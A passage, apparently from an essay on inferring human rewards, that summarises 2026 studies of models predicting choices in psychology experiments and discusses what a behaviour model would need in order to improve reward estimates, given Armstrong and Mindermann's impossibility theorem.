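In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters predicted choices as well as one with 70 billion. For new kinds of task, larger models were clearly better, which suggests that they had learned something more general about human behaviour. Hiding the content of the tasks and feedback removed about three quarters of what the models had learned, so they weren't merely continuing patterns in each person's earlier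 choices.

Small models can also make such predictions. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) describes one built from established ideas about memory. Fitted to 7 million choices in 137 experiments, it predicted well compared with neural networks that are much harder to interpret. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, compared 54 general-purpose language models with people on 13 tasks and found that larger models were not consistently closer to human behaviour.

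A learned model of behaviour would improve reward estimates only if it could predict how a person's choices change when their reward changes. Predicting the next choice from earlier ones is not enough, because an estimator has to infer rewards from choices. Experiments with known payoffs could provide suitable training data if participants adopt the reward they are given, which calibration tasks also require.

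The developer would then need to test whether the model recovers known rewards in kinds of task it was not trained on. Success would support using it in similar situations. In other situations, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem still applies, and the developer has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes as in the tasks with known rewards. For Bob, the developer would have to assume that experiments with known payoffs can show how addiction affects a smoker's choices.
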